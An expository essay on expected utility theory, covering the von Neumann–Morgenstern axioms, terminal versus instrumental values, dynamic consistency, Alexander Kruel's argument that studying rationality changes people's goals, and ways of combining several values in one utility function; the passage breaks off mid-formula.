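# Does maximising expected utility replace an agent's values? Utility functions, goal change and dynamic consistency

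## Utility functions, terminal values and dynamic consistency

Ruth is a doctor who cares about her patients, her children and telling the truth. A colleague advises her to always choose the option with the highest expected utility. If she takes the advice, is she still acting for the sake of the things she cares about, or for the sake of a number?

Expected utility theory is an account of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. An agent who follows it gives each possible outcome a number, its utility, and multiplies that number by the outcome's probability. She then adds up the results for each option and chooses the option with the highest total, called its expected utility. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the theory's rivals, still describes it as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, or fitting means to ends.

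Part of the worry about Ruth comes from the word "utility", which has changed its meaning. R. A. Briggs traces the change in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's companion entry on expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. For the classical utilitarians Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, utility was pleasure or happiness. Most decision theorists now use the word for a measure of preference, so that one outcome has more utility for Ruth than another if and only if she prefers it. (John Broome uses it for objective betterness instead.) Maximising utility in the preference sense doesn't require Ruth to seek pleasure or look after herself. If she prefers giving money to charity over spending it on lavish dinners, or her child's life over her own, her utility function gives the charity and the child the higher numbers.

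### Means and ends

A terminal value is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental value is something she wants only because of what she expects it to bring about. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, gives the example of a man whose sister has pneumonia. He wants to save her life and to give her penicillin. English uses the same verb for both, but he wants to give her penicillin only because he expects it to cure her. If he believed it would kill her, he would fight just as hard to keep it away from her.

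The distinction is hard to draw in words alone. Suppose that saving the sister would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth. The brother would then let her die, so her survival, too, seems to be something he wants only if the consequences are tolerable. Yudkowsky avoids this problem by writing down a small decision system with four parts: a list of outcomes, a list of actions, a utility function that assigns a number to each outcome, and a probability function that gives the chance of each outcome under each action. This system can handle the black hole because "she lives and the Earth survives" and "she lives and the Earth perishes" are separate outcomes with separate numbers.

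The utility function contains terminal values but not instrumental ones. Instrumental values depend on the probability function, particularly on regularities in how one event leads to another, which allow a planner to work back from the cure to the drug and from the drug to the pharmacy. If the brother's beliefs about penicillin change, its instrumental value to him changes too, but his utility function stays the same.

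Yudkowsky compares terminal and instrumental values to two data types in a programming language that doesn't automatically convert one to the other. He separates utility, which belongs to outcomes, from expected utility, which belongs to actions, in the same way. Both are real numbers, as wind speed and temperature are, but they measure different things. He uses this distinction against a philosopher who holds that people care only about their own states of mind. When given the example of a mother who dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck, the philosopher answers that she must still have valued that choice above the others. This is true, but it doesn't support his view, because it concerns how she ranked her actions, and the outcome she was trying to bring about was her son's survival.

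The same argument applies to Ruth. An action can have the highest expected utility for her without expected utility being what she wanted. The formula therefore does not in itself replace her values, though a person who adopts it may still confuse expected utility with what she wants.

### The expected-utility formula

For an action *a*, the formula is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) · *u*(*o*)

where *o* runs over the possible outcomes, P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *o* if the agent does *a*, and *u*(*o*) is the utility of that outcome. Yudkowsky gives the sister's survival a utility of 1 and her death 0, and he supposes that she has a 0.9 chance of living with penicillin and a 0.3 chance without it. Giving the drug then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, against 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3 for withholding it.

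With only two outcomes, the numbers hardly matter so long as the better outcome gets the higher one. With three they do. Briggs works through the case of a walker who must decide whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6:

| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 | 5 |
| Leave it at home | wet: 0 | dry and free: 10 | 4 |

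The walker should take the umbrella. If the numbers change to 4 for dry but encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for dry and free, the ranking of the outcomes stays the same. But taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4, and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it. Anyone who puts values into a utility function therefore has to get the gaps between the numbers right, as well as their order.

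### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Ruth may reasonably ask where such numbers come from, and why she should average them. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern answered both questions by starting from preferences. They worked out what an agent's preferences between gambles must be like for some utility function to fit them, where a gamble is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson set out the result in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015). It rests on four axioms:

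1. Completeness: of any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: if she finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, she finds C at least as good as A.
3. Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, there is some probability at which a gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B for certain.
4. Independence: a preference between two gambles stays the same when one mixes both, in the same proportion, with a third.

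Continuity implies that a person would accept some chance of death to gain ten dollars, which can sound outrageous. Steele and Stefánsson reply that people who deny this would presumably cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill. Independence is harder to defend by appeal to experience, since many people make choices that violate it without seeming irrational.

The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function *u* on outcomes such that she prefers one gamble to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. An example shows how to build the function. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam as a holiday. We can set Amsterdam's utility at 0 and Cardiff's at 1. By continuity, there is some gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam that she finds exactly as good as Bangkok for certain. If that gamble gives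 her a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, then Bangkok's utility is 3/4.

Independence lets her replace Bangkok, as a prize in any gamble, with the Cardiff-or-Amsterdam gamble that she likes equally well. An even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam then becomes a 3/8 chance of Cardiff, and the gamble's expected utility is also 3/8. Every gamble reduces in this way to some overall chance of Cardiff, the best holiday, and she prefers gambles that give a higher chance of it.

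The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. Had she given Amsterdam 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok's utility would have been 4, and expected utility would have ranked her options the same way. If two functions both represent her preferences, one equals the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus a constant. The representation is therefore unique up to scale and zero point, so a negative utility has no special meaning, no outcome is "twice as good" as another in this sense, and one cannot compare the traveller's 3/4 with anyone else's.

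The axioms also don't favour any outcome over any other. If Ruth's preferences satisfy the four axioms, they would still do so if they were all reversed, so that she wanted her patients ill and her children miserable. Her utility function would then be −*u* instead of *u*. *Why you must maximize expected utility* (2012), a LessWrong essay that defends the axioms as conditions for steering the future in a consistent direction, accepts that an agent may care about any feature of the world. It defines an "outcome" as a record of everything in the history of the world that matters to the agent's terminal values. Steele and Stefánsson point out that the description of an outcome can include the fact that the agent herself told a lie in reaching it, so it can account for Ruth's concern for the truth.

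If theorists can redescribe outcomes without limit, they can make almost any pattern of choice fit the axioms, and the theory then rules out very little. Some respond by restricting which differences between outcomes an agent may reasonably care about. Others accept the result and treat the theory as a way of organising a description of someone's desires.

### Two readings of a utility function

Theorists disagree about what a utility function represents. Some think it only summarises an agent's preferences. Others think it measures how much value the agent sees in each outcome, and so explains why she prefers what she does.

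*Decision Theory*, an article on Encyclopedia.com, clearly states the summary reading: rational agents act *as if* they maximised expected utility. They need not calculate anything or even have the concept, and the theory is used to assess the results of whatever procedure they use. On this view, Ruth may have been maximising expected utility for years without hearing of it. A patient's recovery has a high utility because she prefers it, so its utility can't explain her preference. Steele and Stefánsson concede that expected utility theory lacks the resources to describe an agent's reasons for her preferences.

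On the value reading, utility measures how much an outcome is worth to the agent, and so it can explain the agent's choices. In 1738 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli considered a lottery ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. Paying 9,000 ducats for it may be sensible for a rich man but not for a pauper. Bernoulli's explanation was that each further ducat is worth less to a person the more he already has, so a pauper who can be sure of 9,000 ducats gives up too much by gambling them. But a second pauper, to whom every ducat is worth the same, might refuse the ticket because he dislikes risk. If the two paupers' preferences between gambles agree, the von Neumann–Morgenstern construction yields the same utility function for both, so the function doesn't show which explanation applies to which pauper.

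The French economist Maurice Allais objected to the theory on these grounds. According to the economist John Quiggin's *Expected utility* (2002), Allais held that a proper analysis needs both a measure of the utility of wealth under certainty and a separate description of the agent's attitude to uncertainty. Quiggin adds that later "rank-dependent" theories, to which he contributed, have strengthened Allais's position by keeping the two apart.

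Briggs reports a more general objection to reading values off the theorem, raised by several philosophers, that being representable by a utility function is not the same as having one. If a person can be represented as having coherent beliefs and maximising expected utility, she can also be represented, with different numbers, as having incoherent beliefs and failing to maximise it. Something besides her preferences must determine which description is true of her. The theorem alone therefore supports the summary reading, and the value reading requires further evidence about how much the agent cares about each thing.

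If Ruth's utility function summarises her preferences, her colleague's advice gives her no new aim and requires only that her preferences be consistent. If the function is supposed to measure her values, it is a claim about her that may be false. A function that left out truth-telling, or gave it too little weight, would lead her away from something she cares about even if she maximised it without error.

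### Dynamic consistency

Ruth's preferences must also be consistent over time if she is to complete anything that takes more than one choice. An agent is dynamically consistent if, at each later choice, she carries out the plan she judged best at the start, unless she learns something the plan didn't account for. The LessWrong Wiki's *Dynamic inconsistency* gives an example of inconsistency. On Tuesday, a man decides that if he buys whisky in the next day's sale and feels extremely tempted to drink it before the weekend, he should still leave it alone. On Wednesday he buys it, feels tempted and drinks it. This is inconsistent because his plan had already accounted for the temptation.

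An agent can change course without failing in this way. Suppose that on Tuesday the man thinks smoking is worth the money, and on Wednesday he learns that it causes lung cancer and changes his mind. The probability he assigns to cancer if he smokes, P(*o* | *a*), has changed, but his utilities have not, and he might well go on smoking if someone could remove the risk. An even clearer case is if he doesn't want to swim on Tuesday but does on Wednesday, because on Tuesday he had no view about swimming on Wednesday.

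An expected-utility maximiser whose utility function stays fixed will keep her plans, and the formula shows why. Let Ruth decide in advance how to treat a patient if a test comes back positive, which has probability *p* whatever she decides. The expected utility of her whole plan is

*p* · EU(treatment, given a positive result) + (1 − *p*) · EU(what she does, given a negative result)

The second term is the same whichever treatment she plans for a positive result. The best plan must therefore contain the treatment with the highest expected utility given that result. If the result is positive, she adopts the probabilities she previously held on the supposition that it would be, a rule philosophers call conditionalisation. Her comparison of the treatments is then the same as before, so she ranks them the same way. According to Steele and Stefánsson, the economist Peter Hammond argued for a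 converse, that among agents who foresee their own later choices, only those who maximise expected utility and conditionalise can always follow through on the plan they thought best. His critics dispute the assumptions.

The calculation for Ruth assumed that she used the same utility function before and after the test. The four axioms don't guarantee this, because they constrain her preferences at one time only. If the man with the whisky ranked waiting above drinking on Tuesday and drinking above waiting on Wednesday, no single utility function fits both days, even though his preferences may satisfy all four axioms on each day. Perhaps his valuation changed, as it does in people who discount later rewards and value the nearer one more as it approaches, or perhaps it stayed the same and he acted against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes how each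 choice in a series can seem perfectly suited to a person's concerns while the series as a whole serves them badly.

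## The argument that maximising expected utility changes an agent's goals

Alexander Kruel, who posted on the forum LessWrong as XiXiDu, argued in 2011 that people who study rationality have little reason to expect their utility functions to stay fixed the way Ruth's did. In his view, studying rationality changes what people want, even though they take it up to get more of what they already want.

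Kruel made the argument in *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a post against Yudkowsky's proposal for what a very powerful artificial intelligence should do. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the AI would do what existing humans would want it to do if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it could, and understood and controlled themselves better. It would act on those wants only to the extent that most people would then share them. Kruel objected that nobody can improve people in these ways without changing what they want. His objection applies equally to a doctor who learns some decision theory hoping to treat her patients better.

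### The hunter and the cooperator

Kruel compares a hunter-gatherer, who cares about killing animals and becoming chief, with a computer scientist, who cares about whether a large random pattern in Conway's Game of Life (a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules) could end up blank. Kruel puts most of the difference down to education, culture and surroundings, and thinks the same hunter might have become a vegetarian mathematician in other circumstances. It would be odd to say that the hunter really wants to solve mathematical problems and doesn't know it. Kruel concludes that there is no set of values a person "really" wants.

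Kruel then supposes that the hunter studies rationality in order to hunt better and feed his tribe. Along the way, the hunter learns about ethical theories such as utilitarianism, and he ends up wanting to eliminate poverty in "Obscureistan", an imaginary faraway country. Kruel asks how much of this new desire comes from using rationality to reach the hunter's old goals, and how much is a side effect of using it.

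Kruel's other example is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players chooses to cooperate or defect. Suppose two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each, but a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player gets more points by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both get more if both cooperate than if both defect. Kruel imagines an agent who tends to cooperate until she learns game theory, and then defects. He asks whether learning it helped her achieve her goal, or replaced one of her goals with another that is supposedly more valuable.

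### Five separate claims

In an earlier post, Kruel had asked whether expected-utility maximisation destroys complex values. One unit of utility is as good as any other, he reasoned, so if one of an agent's values takes far fewer resources to satisfy than the rest, she will get the most utility by devoting all her resources to it. She could avoid this by reassigning her utilities, but he thought that would make her inconsistent.

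The two posts run together at least five claims:

1. One value crowds out the rest.
2. "Maximise utility" becomes a goal of its own.
3. The demand for consistency forces an agent to change her preferences.
4. Learning changes an agent's goals over time.
5. A maximiser would rewrite her own goals.

Any of these claims could be true while the others are false. An agent who puts all her resources into the value that is easiest to promote may have the same utility function as before, because only her behaviour has narrowed. An agent whose goals change as she learns has a new utility function, but she might have acquired it from a novel or a friend without ever hearing of expected utility. The hunter is an example of learning. The cooperator is harder to place, because she may have changed her goals, adopted "get the highest number" as a goal, or simply made a mistake.

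### Utilities as a record of values

In reply to Kruel's earlier post, several people said that utilities only represent what an agent values. On their account, "maximise utility" is shorthand for fulfilling one's values as far as possible, and an agent who values variety will have a utility function that reflects it. One commenter gave the example of an agent who values both kittens and mathematics, and who needn't keep buying kittens forever just because they are cheap.

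This is a good answer to the claim that one value must displace the rest, but it didn't satisfy Kruel. If an agent may assign utilities however she likes, he replied, she could assign an enormous utility to futures in which a danger passes without her effort, and then call her idleness rational. To rule this out, he thought, she has to measure utility by some physical fact. But if she measures it by pleasant bodily sensations, she should find the most efficient way to produce them and give up nearly everything else. If she measures it by lives worth living, saving lives will outweigh all her other concerns. Utility therefore seemed to him either arbitrary or destructive of the values it was supposed to record.

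The von Neumann–Morgenstern construction avoids both results. The traveller's 3/4 for Bangkok had no physical unit, but it came from her preferences between gambles, so she couldn't have picked it at will. One of Kruel's critics similarly advised finding out what you actually want, rather than what is convenient or mathematically elegant, and making that your utility function. An agent who truly preferred the idle futures would still count as consistent, so the theory gives no grounds for criticising her, and Kruel's critics were content with that.

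Kruel also used companies as an example. He thought they resemble rational maximisers more closely than people do, and they mostly specialise in a few products. But a commenter pointed out that specialists trade what they make for what they don't make. A baker who sells only bread may spend the money on shoes and concert tickets.

Another commenter worried that a utility function could be slightly wrong because its author overlooked an obscure value, which a powerful maximiser could then sacrifice entirely. The commenter therefore proposed that the maximiser should optimise no faster than people can find the errors. Replying that utilities only keep track of values doesn't remove this danger, because somebody may have kept track of them incorrectly.

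The reply also leaves open the possibility that someone will want to maximise expected utility for its own sake. In *A desire that thwarts decision theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz allows that a person may value maximising expected utility, just as she may value wealth or wisdom. One way to lower the risk is to use the formula less. When Kruel asked how to apply it to achieve his goals, the answer in *Real-life expected utility maximization [response to XiXiDu]* was "don't". People usually choose the option that feels most attractive, and even when they build an explicit model of their situation, they rely on intuition to build it.

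### "The utility function is not up for grabs"

Members of LessWrong also had a slogan for this dispute. In *The Utility Function Is Not Up For Grabs*, Nesov and Davis explain that the constraints of decision theory are meant to help a person win and don't specify what counts as winning. Rationality therefore can't require the hunter to care about Obscureistan, and he has misread decision theory if he says it gave him a reason to.

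Davis's first version of the entry made an exception to the slogan only for logically contradictory wants. Nesov later extended the exception to cases in which a person was mistaken about what she wanted, on the grounds that beliefs about one's goals can be false as well as incoherent.

Inconsistent preferences are an exception, because the demand for consistency can force them to change. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has to give up at least one of these preferences before a utility function can represent her preferences. Decision theory doesn't determine which one, so she has to decide based on something else she cares about, or choose without a reason.

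The slogan doesn't answer the claim that learning changes goals, because that claim is about causes. Arithmetic gives a student no reason to dislike poetry, but ten years of studying nothing else might still make him dislike it. Kruel asked what happens to people who take up the methods of rationality, and showing that the methods don't justify the result doesn't answer that question. The slogan also doesn't establish whether an agent who could rewrite her goals would do so, which depends on how she would evaluate the change beforehand.

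Nesov's extension creates a further difficulty because if a person can be wrong about what she wants, a defender of the slogan can describe any change of goals as a discovery. The defender can say that the hunter always cared about distant strangers and noticed this only through study. This may be true of some hunters. But if it is true of every hunter by definition, no example could show whether Kruel is right, and his question remains unanswered.

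### Has the defector confused herself?

A commenter on Kruel's post said that the cooperator changed because of confusion, not increased rationality. He argued that learning game theory will change her mind only if it shows her a better way to get what she already wants, or if she misunderstands it and comes to think of defecting as the "rational" thing to do. If she had cooperated to avoid hurting the other player, no amount of game theory should dissuade her.

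The numbers support him. Suppose that she cares about the other player's points exactly as much as her own:

| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Her own points if she cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Her own points if she defects | 5 | 1 |
| Her utility if she cooperates | 3 + 3 = 6 | 0 + 5 = 5 |
| Her utility if she defects | 5 + 0 = 5 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

Cooperating always gets her more utility, even though defecting always gets her more points. She doesn't have to be perfectly impartial for this to be true. If she counts each of the other player's points as worth *k* of her own, cooperating is better against a cooperator when 3 + 3*k* > 5, and against a defector when 5*k* > 1 + *k*. Both hold if *k* is greater than 2/3. Game theory then recommends cooperating, which she was already doing. Her mistake was to treat the points as her utilities.

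Not every new defector has made this mistake. Another player might have cared only about her own points from the start, and cooperated because she hadn't noticed that defecting would get her more. Learning game theory helped her pursue the goal she already had. A third might have cared about other players and stopped caring during the course, perhaps because all the examples featured people who didn't care. She has lost one of her goals, as Kruel feared. All three women now defect, so we can't tell from their behaviour in the game which of them has changed her values.

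The commenter's reply is therefore an argument against the idea that game theory requires the cooperator to become selfish, but it doesn't show that she won't become selfish. Someone who spends years mistaking the points for her own utilities may even gradually come to care about nothing else. Finding out whether economics courses do this to students requires experiments.

### A test for a change of terminal values

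An agent may choose differently because her probabilities have changed or because her utilities have. One can test for a change in utilities by checking whether she ranks complete outcomes differently. A complete outcome includes everything relevant that happens, so it leaves no facts for her to be wrong about. If she ranks two of them differently after learning something, her values must have changed.

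In practice one would describe several outcomes in full and ask her to rank them before she begins her studies and again afterwards. One would also ask her to compare gambles with stated odds, such as an even chance of the best and worst outcomes against the middle one for certain, because a ranking doesn't show how large the gaps between outcomes are. If all her answers stay the same, her utility function hasn't changed. If only her answers about gambles change, she may just have become more or less willing to take risks. One should write down her first answers, since people who have changed their minds can misremember what they used to think.

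Suppose a hunter gives up hunting for farming. He wants his tribe to eat through the winter, and he also enjoys hunting for its own sake. His utilities are 1 if the tribe lives on game, 0.8 if it lives on grain and 0 if it goes hungry. At first he thinks that hunting has a 0.7 chance of feeding everyone and farming a 0.2 chance. He then learns to store seed and raises his estimate for farming to 0.9.

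| | Before learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 |
| Farming | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 |

The hunter's terminal values don't change when he takes up farming. He would still rank a winter on game above a winter on grain, by the same margin, although anyone watching might think he had stopped caring about hunting. Kruel observes that being able to get meat from a supermarket changes the value of hunting. It certainly changes the instrumental value, and a commenter complained that many of the goals Kruel describes as terminal are really instrumental in this way. The commenter thought a person could go from feeding a tribe to proving theorems without any fundamental change in priorities if, for instance, he wanted status or an interesting puzzle in both cases.

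The result is different for a hunter who used to give a stranger's survival a tenth of the weight of a tribesman's and now counts them equally. Suppose he compares a winter in which one tribesman lives and five strangers starve with one in which the tribesman starves and the five strangers live. The first used to be worth 1 to him and the second 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The first is still worth 1, but the second is now worth 5. He has changed a terminal value, because both descriptions already include who lives and who dies, so no new information about strangers could have reversed his preference.

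Kruel's hunter could be of either kind. Suppose he still gives a person in Obscureistan a tenth of the weight he gives a tribesman, and he learns that the grain needed to keep one tribesman alive would save fifty people there. Sending the grain would be worth 50 × 0.1 = 5 to him and keeping it would be worth 1, so he would send it without having changed his values. His new concern for distant poverty is evidence of a changed goal only if he would have kept the grain before, had he known everything he knows now.

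If he does count strangers equally, he got that weight from utilitarianism, which Kruel mentions as one of the things the hunter learns. The expected-utility formula doesn't determine the weight, since it works as well with 0.1 as with 1. Utilitarianism and the formula are easy to confuse because people often use them together. *Expected Utility Maximization*, an essay on a website about utilitarianism, combines the formula with an explicit assumption of impartial welfarism, the view that what matters is how well lives go and that everyone's life counts equally. Someone who rejects that assumption can still maximise expected utility.

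Writing down a utility function may nevertheless change a person's values through its psychological effects. The researcher Richard Ngo, writing as ricraz in *ricraz's shortform*, describes a process he calls value systematisation, in which ordinary moral dispositions, such as caring about other people's welfare, combine into something much more utilitarian. A person formalising her values may feel a similar pull, because equal weights for everyone are easier to write down and defend than a long list of exceptions for friends and family. The theory doesn't require equal weights, and she could check whether the exercise had changed her values by comparing her answers to the same moral questions before and after.

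### New experiences and new concepts

Some changes of taste follow from values an agent already has. Kruel says that knowing more can remove a desire, since someone who already knew a film wouldn't watch it. But seeing a film for the first time and seeing it again are different outcomes, and a person may always have valued the first more. A commenter replied that he might well recommend a film he had enjoyed without wanting to see it again. He explained that under Yudkowsky's proposal, the better-informed self says what the earlier self should want, which may differ from what the better-informed self wants now. This answers the film example, but a hunter who now counts strangers equally may give his earlier self advice that the earlier self would have hated.

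Another commenter thought that Kruel made too much of circumstances. If what people want depends on their situation, the commenter argued, we should ask what general principles they would use to decide in each situation. This works when the agent already accepts the principle. A hunter might hope to have time for mathematics if he ever comes to love it, and then his later life as a mathematician satisfies a preference he had as a hunter. It works less well if the principle only describes what he would come to want under each kind of upbringing, because any change of values would fit that description, including one he would now fight to prevent.

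Kruel asks how a stone-age hunter who learns about opera could assign a utility to it when he can't define it in terms of his previous goals. One answer in the discussion was that his utility function already contains a value for opera, and he is uncertain about that value as he might be about any other fact. This assumes a lot about the hunter. A safer claim is that his old ranking did not include opera and he has now extended it. If he still ranks all the old outcomes as he did before, he has lost none of his earlier values.

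New concepts can cause more trouble than new experiences, because they may divide something he already cares about. Suppose he wants to feed his tribe, which he has always taken to mean both his blood relations and the people who share his camp. Then he learns that half the camp are unrelated to him and that he has cousins across the river. His goal could now mean feeding his relations or feeding the camp, and he has never had to choose between them. Whichever he chooses, he can truthfully say that he is still trying to feed his tribe, and there may be nothing in his earlier ranking that makes the choice wrong.

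### People without a settled ranking

The test assumes that a ranking exists. *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* argues that an extremely complex utility function could in principle model a person's preferences, but so could infinitely many other kinds of model. A utility function suits the design of a machine that should have stable preferences. It may be a poor choice for modelling people, and its assumptions may lead us to expect more order in their preferences than there is.

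Terminal and instrumental values may also be harder to separate in people than in Yudkowsky's small decision system. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he wrongly thinks it is in there. His values are easy to separate because he knows that he wants the diamond and would ask for box B if he knew where it was. In the discussion *People are happy, by definition, if their actual values are fulfilled*, a commenter instead imagines people who value blue boxes because their ancestors could always exchange one for food at a jeweller's. These people don't know this history and can't say whether they want the box for itself. The commenter doubts that the question always makes sense.

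A person's answers can also vary with her mood. *Topics to discuss CEV* notes that the same person in two emotional states may want such different things that it is as if she were two people, and asks whether there is any good way to decide which set of wants is hers. A commenter there would rather use people's present desires than their extrapolated ones. That avoids relying on a hypothetical wiser self, but it doesn't help if present desires change with mood.

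The test is still useful, though these objections limit it. The hunter may be certain that he would save his daughter before a stranger, but have no stable view about whether a cousin should come before ten strangers. If his answer about his daughter changes after a year of moral philosophy, that is good evidence that he values something differently. His answer about the cousin might have changed anyway, so one would need to ask him about it on several days before he starts studying. If his answers vary as much over those days as they do between the start and end of the year, they give no reason to think that his studies changed his mind.

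## Putting several values into one utility function

One of Kruel's critics thought he expected a single value to crowd out the rest because he pictured a utility function as a weighted sum. The critic's example was someone who values pleasure, kittens and mathematical knowledge, and who writes

U = 100*p* + 50*k* + 25*m*

where *p*, *k* and *m* are the amounts she has of each. Suppose a unit of pleasure costs her $10, a kitten $1 and a unit of mathematical knowledge $20. A dollar adds 100/10 = 10 to her utility if she spends it on pleasure, 50 if she spends it on kittens, and 25/20 = 1.25 if she spends it on mathematics. These rates stay the same however much she buys. With $600 she therefore buys 600 kittens and nothing else, even though she gave a unit of pleasure twice the weight of a kitten.

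Someone who really wants 600 kittens would accept this outcome. But most people who say they value all three things would be dismayed by it, which is evidence that the sum doesn't describe their preferences.

### Products, logarithms and caps

The critic suggested multiplying the values instead, as in U = *p*³*k*²*m*, where the exponents act as weights. The value of another unit then depends on what she already has. If she has 100 kittens and 2 units of mathematics, one more kitten raises her utility by about 2% and one more unit of mathematics by 50%. A unit of mathematics costs twenty times as much as a kitten, but spending the same $20 on kittens would raise her utility by only 44%, so mathematics is the better buy.

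If she is spending *x* dollars on pleasure, *y* on kittens and *z* on mathematics, one more dollar spent on pleasure increases her pleasure by a fraction 1/*x* and her utility by a fraction of about 3/*x*. One more dollar spent on kittens increases her utility by a fraction of about 2/*y*, and one more spent on mathematics by about 1/*z*. When these utility gains are unequal, she can do better by moving money to where the gain is larger. They are equal when she divides her money in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1. With $600 she spends $300, $200 and $100, which buys 30 units of pleasure, 200 kittens and 5 units of mathematics.

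Another commenter asked why a utility function should be a product any more than a sum, since nothing else about people is mathematically elegant. The critic agreed, and had meant the product only as one way to make several values count. The product is zero if any one of the three amounts is zero, so a life full of pleasure and kittens but without mathematics would be no better than a life with none of the three.

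Addition isn't what went wrong the first time, either. The natural logarithm of the product is

ln U = 3 ln *p* + 2 ln *k* + ln *m*

which is a sum, and it leads to exactly the same purchases, because the logarithm goes up whenever the product does. It differs from the first sum in that each term grows more and more slowly. Another way to get variety is to let a value run out. One commenter described wanting ice cream less when he had eaten it recently, so that he ate ice cream on some days and read books or saw friends on others. A crude version keeps the first sum but counts only the first 100 kittens and the first 30 units of pleasure. The shopper then spends $100 on kittens, $300 on pleasure, and the remaining $200 on 10 units of mathematics.

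Weighted sums are tempting partly because they are accurate for small changes. Suppose the shopper with the logarithmic utility function owns 30 units of pleasure, 200 kittens and 5 units of mathematics. A unit of pleasure is then worth ten kittens to her, and a unit of mathematics twenty. A researcher who measured these rates could write down 10*p* + *k* + 20*m*, which would predict her small trades well. If the price of a kitten then falls to 99 cents, the shopper still spends $200 on kittens and gets 202 of them. But anyone who maximises the researcher's sum on her behalf will spend all $600 on kittens, because a dollar spent on kittens now adds slightly more to the sum than a dollar spent on anything else. This purchase is far from the quantities at which the researcher measured the weights, so the weights no longer match her preferences.

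People can also invoke diminishing returns where they don't apply. In one survey, people offered about $80 to save 2,000 birds and about the same to save 20,000. A commenter argued that diminishing returns on birds can't explain this. With a billion birds alive, saving 2,000 hardly changes the total, so the next 2,000 should be worth about as much as the last. Saving ten such groups should then be worth about $800, at least to someone for whom $800 is still a small part of her wealth. Anyone who builds diminishing returns into a utility function therefore has to consider how quickly the value falls over the range in question.

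### What gambles add

The product and its logarithm rank every purchase the same way, so nobody could tell from the shopper's receipts which one is her utility function. But they imply different attitudes to risk. Suppose someone offers to toss a fair coin and either double her $600 budget or halve it.

| Utility function | Purchases with $600 (*p*, *k*, *m*) | Utility without the gamble | Expected utility with it | Her choice |
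|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100*p* + 50*k* + 25*m* | 0, 600, 0 | 30,000 | 37,500 | accept |
| *p*³*k*²*m* | 30, 200, 5 | 5.4 billion | 173 billion | accept |
| 3 ln *p* + 2 ln *k* + ln *m* | 30, 200, 5 | 22.4 | 22.4 | indifferent |
| The first sum, with caps | 30, 100, 10 | 8,250 | 8,000 | refuse |

With the product, doubling her budget doubles all three amounts and multiplies her utility by 2³ × 2² × 2 = 64, while halving it divides her utility by 64. An even chance of each gives her an expected utility about 32 times her current utility, so she accepts. She would accept with any chance of doubling above 1 in 65. With the logarithm, doubling adds 6 ln 2 to her utility and halving subtracts the same amount, so an even chance leaves her indifferent.

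We can therefore find the right form by asking her how high the chance of doubling would have to be for her to be indifferent. The product fits her if she answers 1/65, its logarithm if she answers 1/2, its sixth root if she answers 1/3, and −1 divided by that sixth root if she answers 2/3. She would buy 30 units of pleasure, 200 kittens and 5 units of mathematics under all four functions. All four also imply that her attitude to the gamble stays the same as she gets richer, which we could check by asking her again with a budget of $6,000.

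The economist Larry Selden credits his colleagues Kihlstrom and Mirman with noticing that an agent's attitude to risk is distinct from her ranking of bundles of goods. A utility function inferred from what people buy may therefore misrepresent how they value risky prospects. For example, the product of the quantities of each good may correctly predict a shopper's purchases, but maximising its expected value would also have her stake everything she has on a 2% chance of doubling it.

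An agent's choices between gambles can also show whether any sum of separate terms, one for each value, could represent her preferences. Suppose she has 30 units of pleasure and 200 kittens, and can choose between two coin tosses. In the first, heads doubles both amounts and tails halves both. In the second, heads doubles her pleasure and halves her kittens, and tails does the reverse. Each toss gives her an even chance of 60 or 15 units of pleasure and an even chance of 400 or 100 kittens. The tosses differ only in which amounts come together. If her utility is a sum of separate terms, she must be indifferent between the tosses, even if the terms use logarithms or caps. If her utility is the product, the first toss multiplies it by about 16 on average and the second by 1.25, so she much prefers the first.

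*Conditional Utility, Utility Independence, and Utility Networks* (2013) calls attributes "additive independent" when an agent is indifferent in this way, so that her preferences between gambles depend only on the separate probabilities for each attribute and not on how the attributes go together. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2012) uses the fact that such an agent's utility function is a sum of one-attribute functions. Many people won't meet this condition. If money is worth more to a person who is well enough to enjoy it, she will prefer an even chance of having both health and wealth or neither to an even chance of having only health or only wealth. *Graphical Models for Preference and Utility* (2013) gives a utility function for health and wealth that fails the condition.

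A more flexible form covers cases like hers. *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models* (2016) gives it in a passage that cites the decision theorists Keeney and Raiffa. For two values, each on a scale *u* from 0 at its worst level to 1 at its best, it comes to

U = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ − *c* · *w*₁*w*₂ · *u*₁*u*₂

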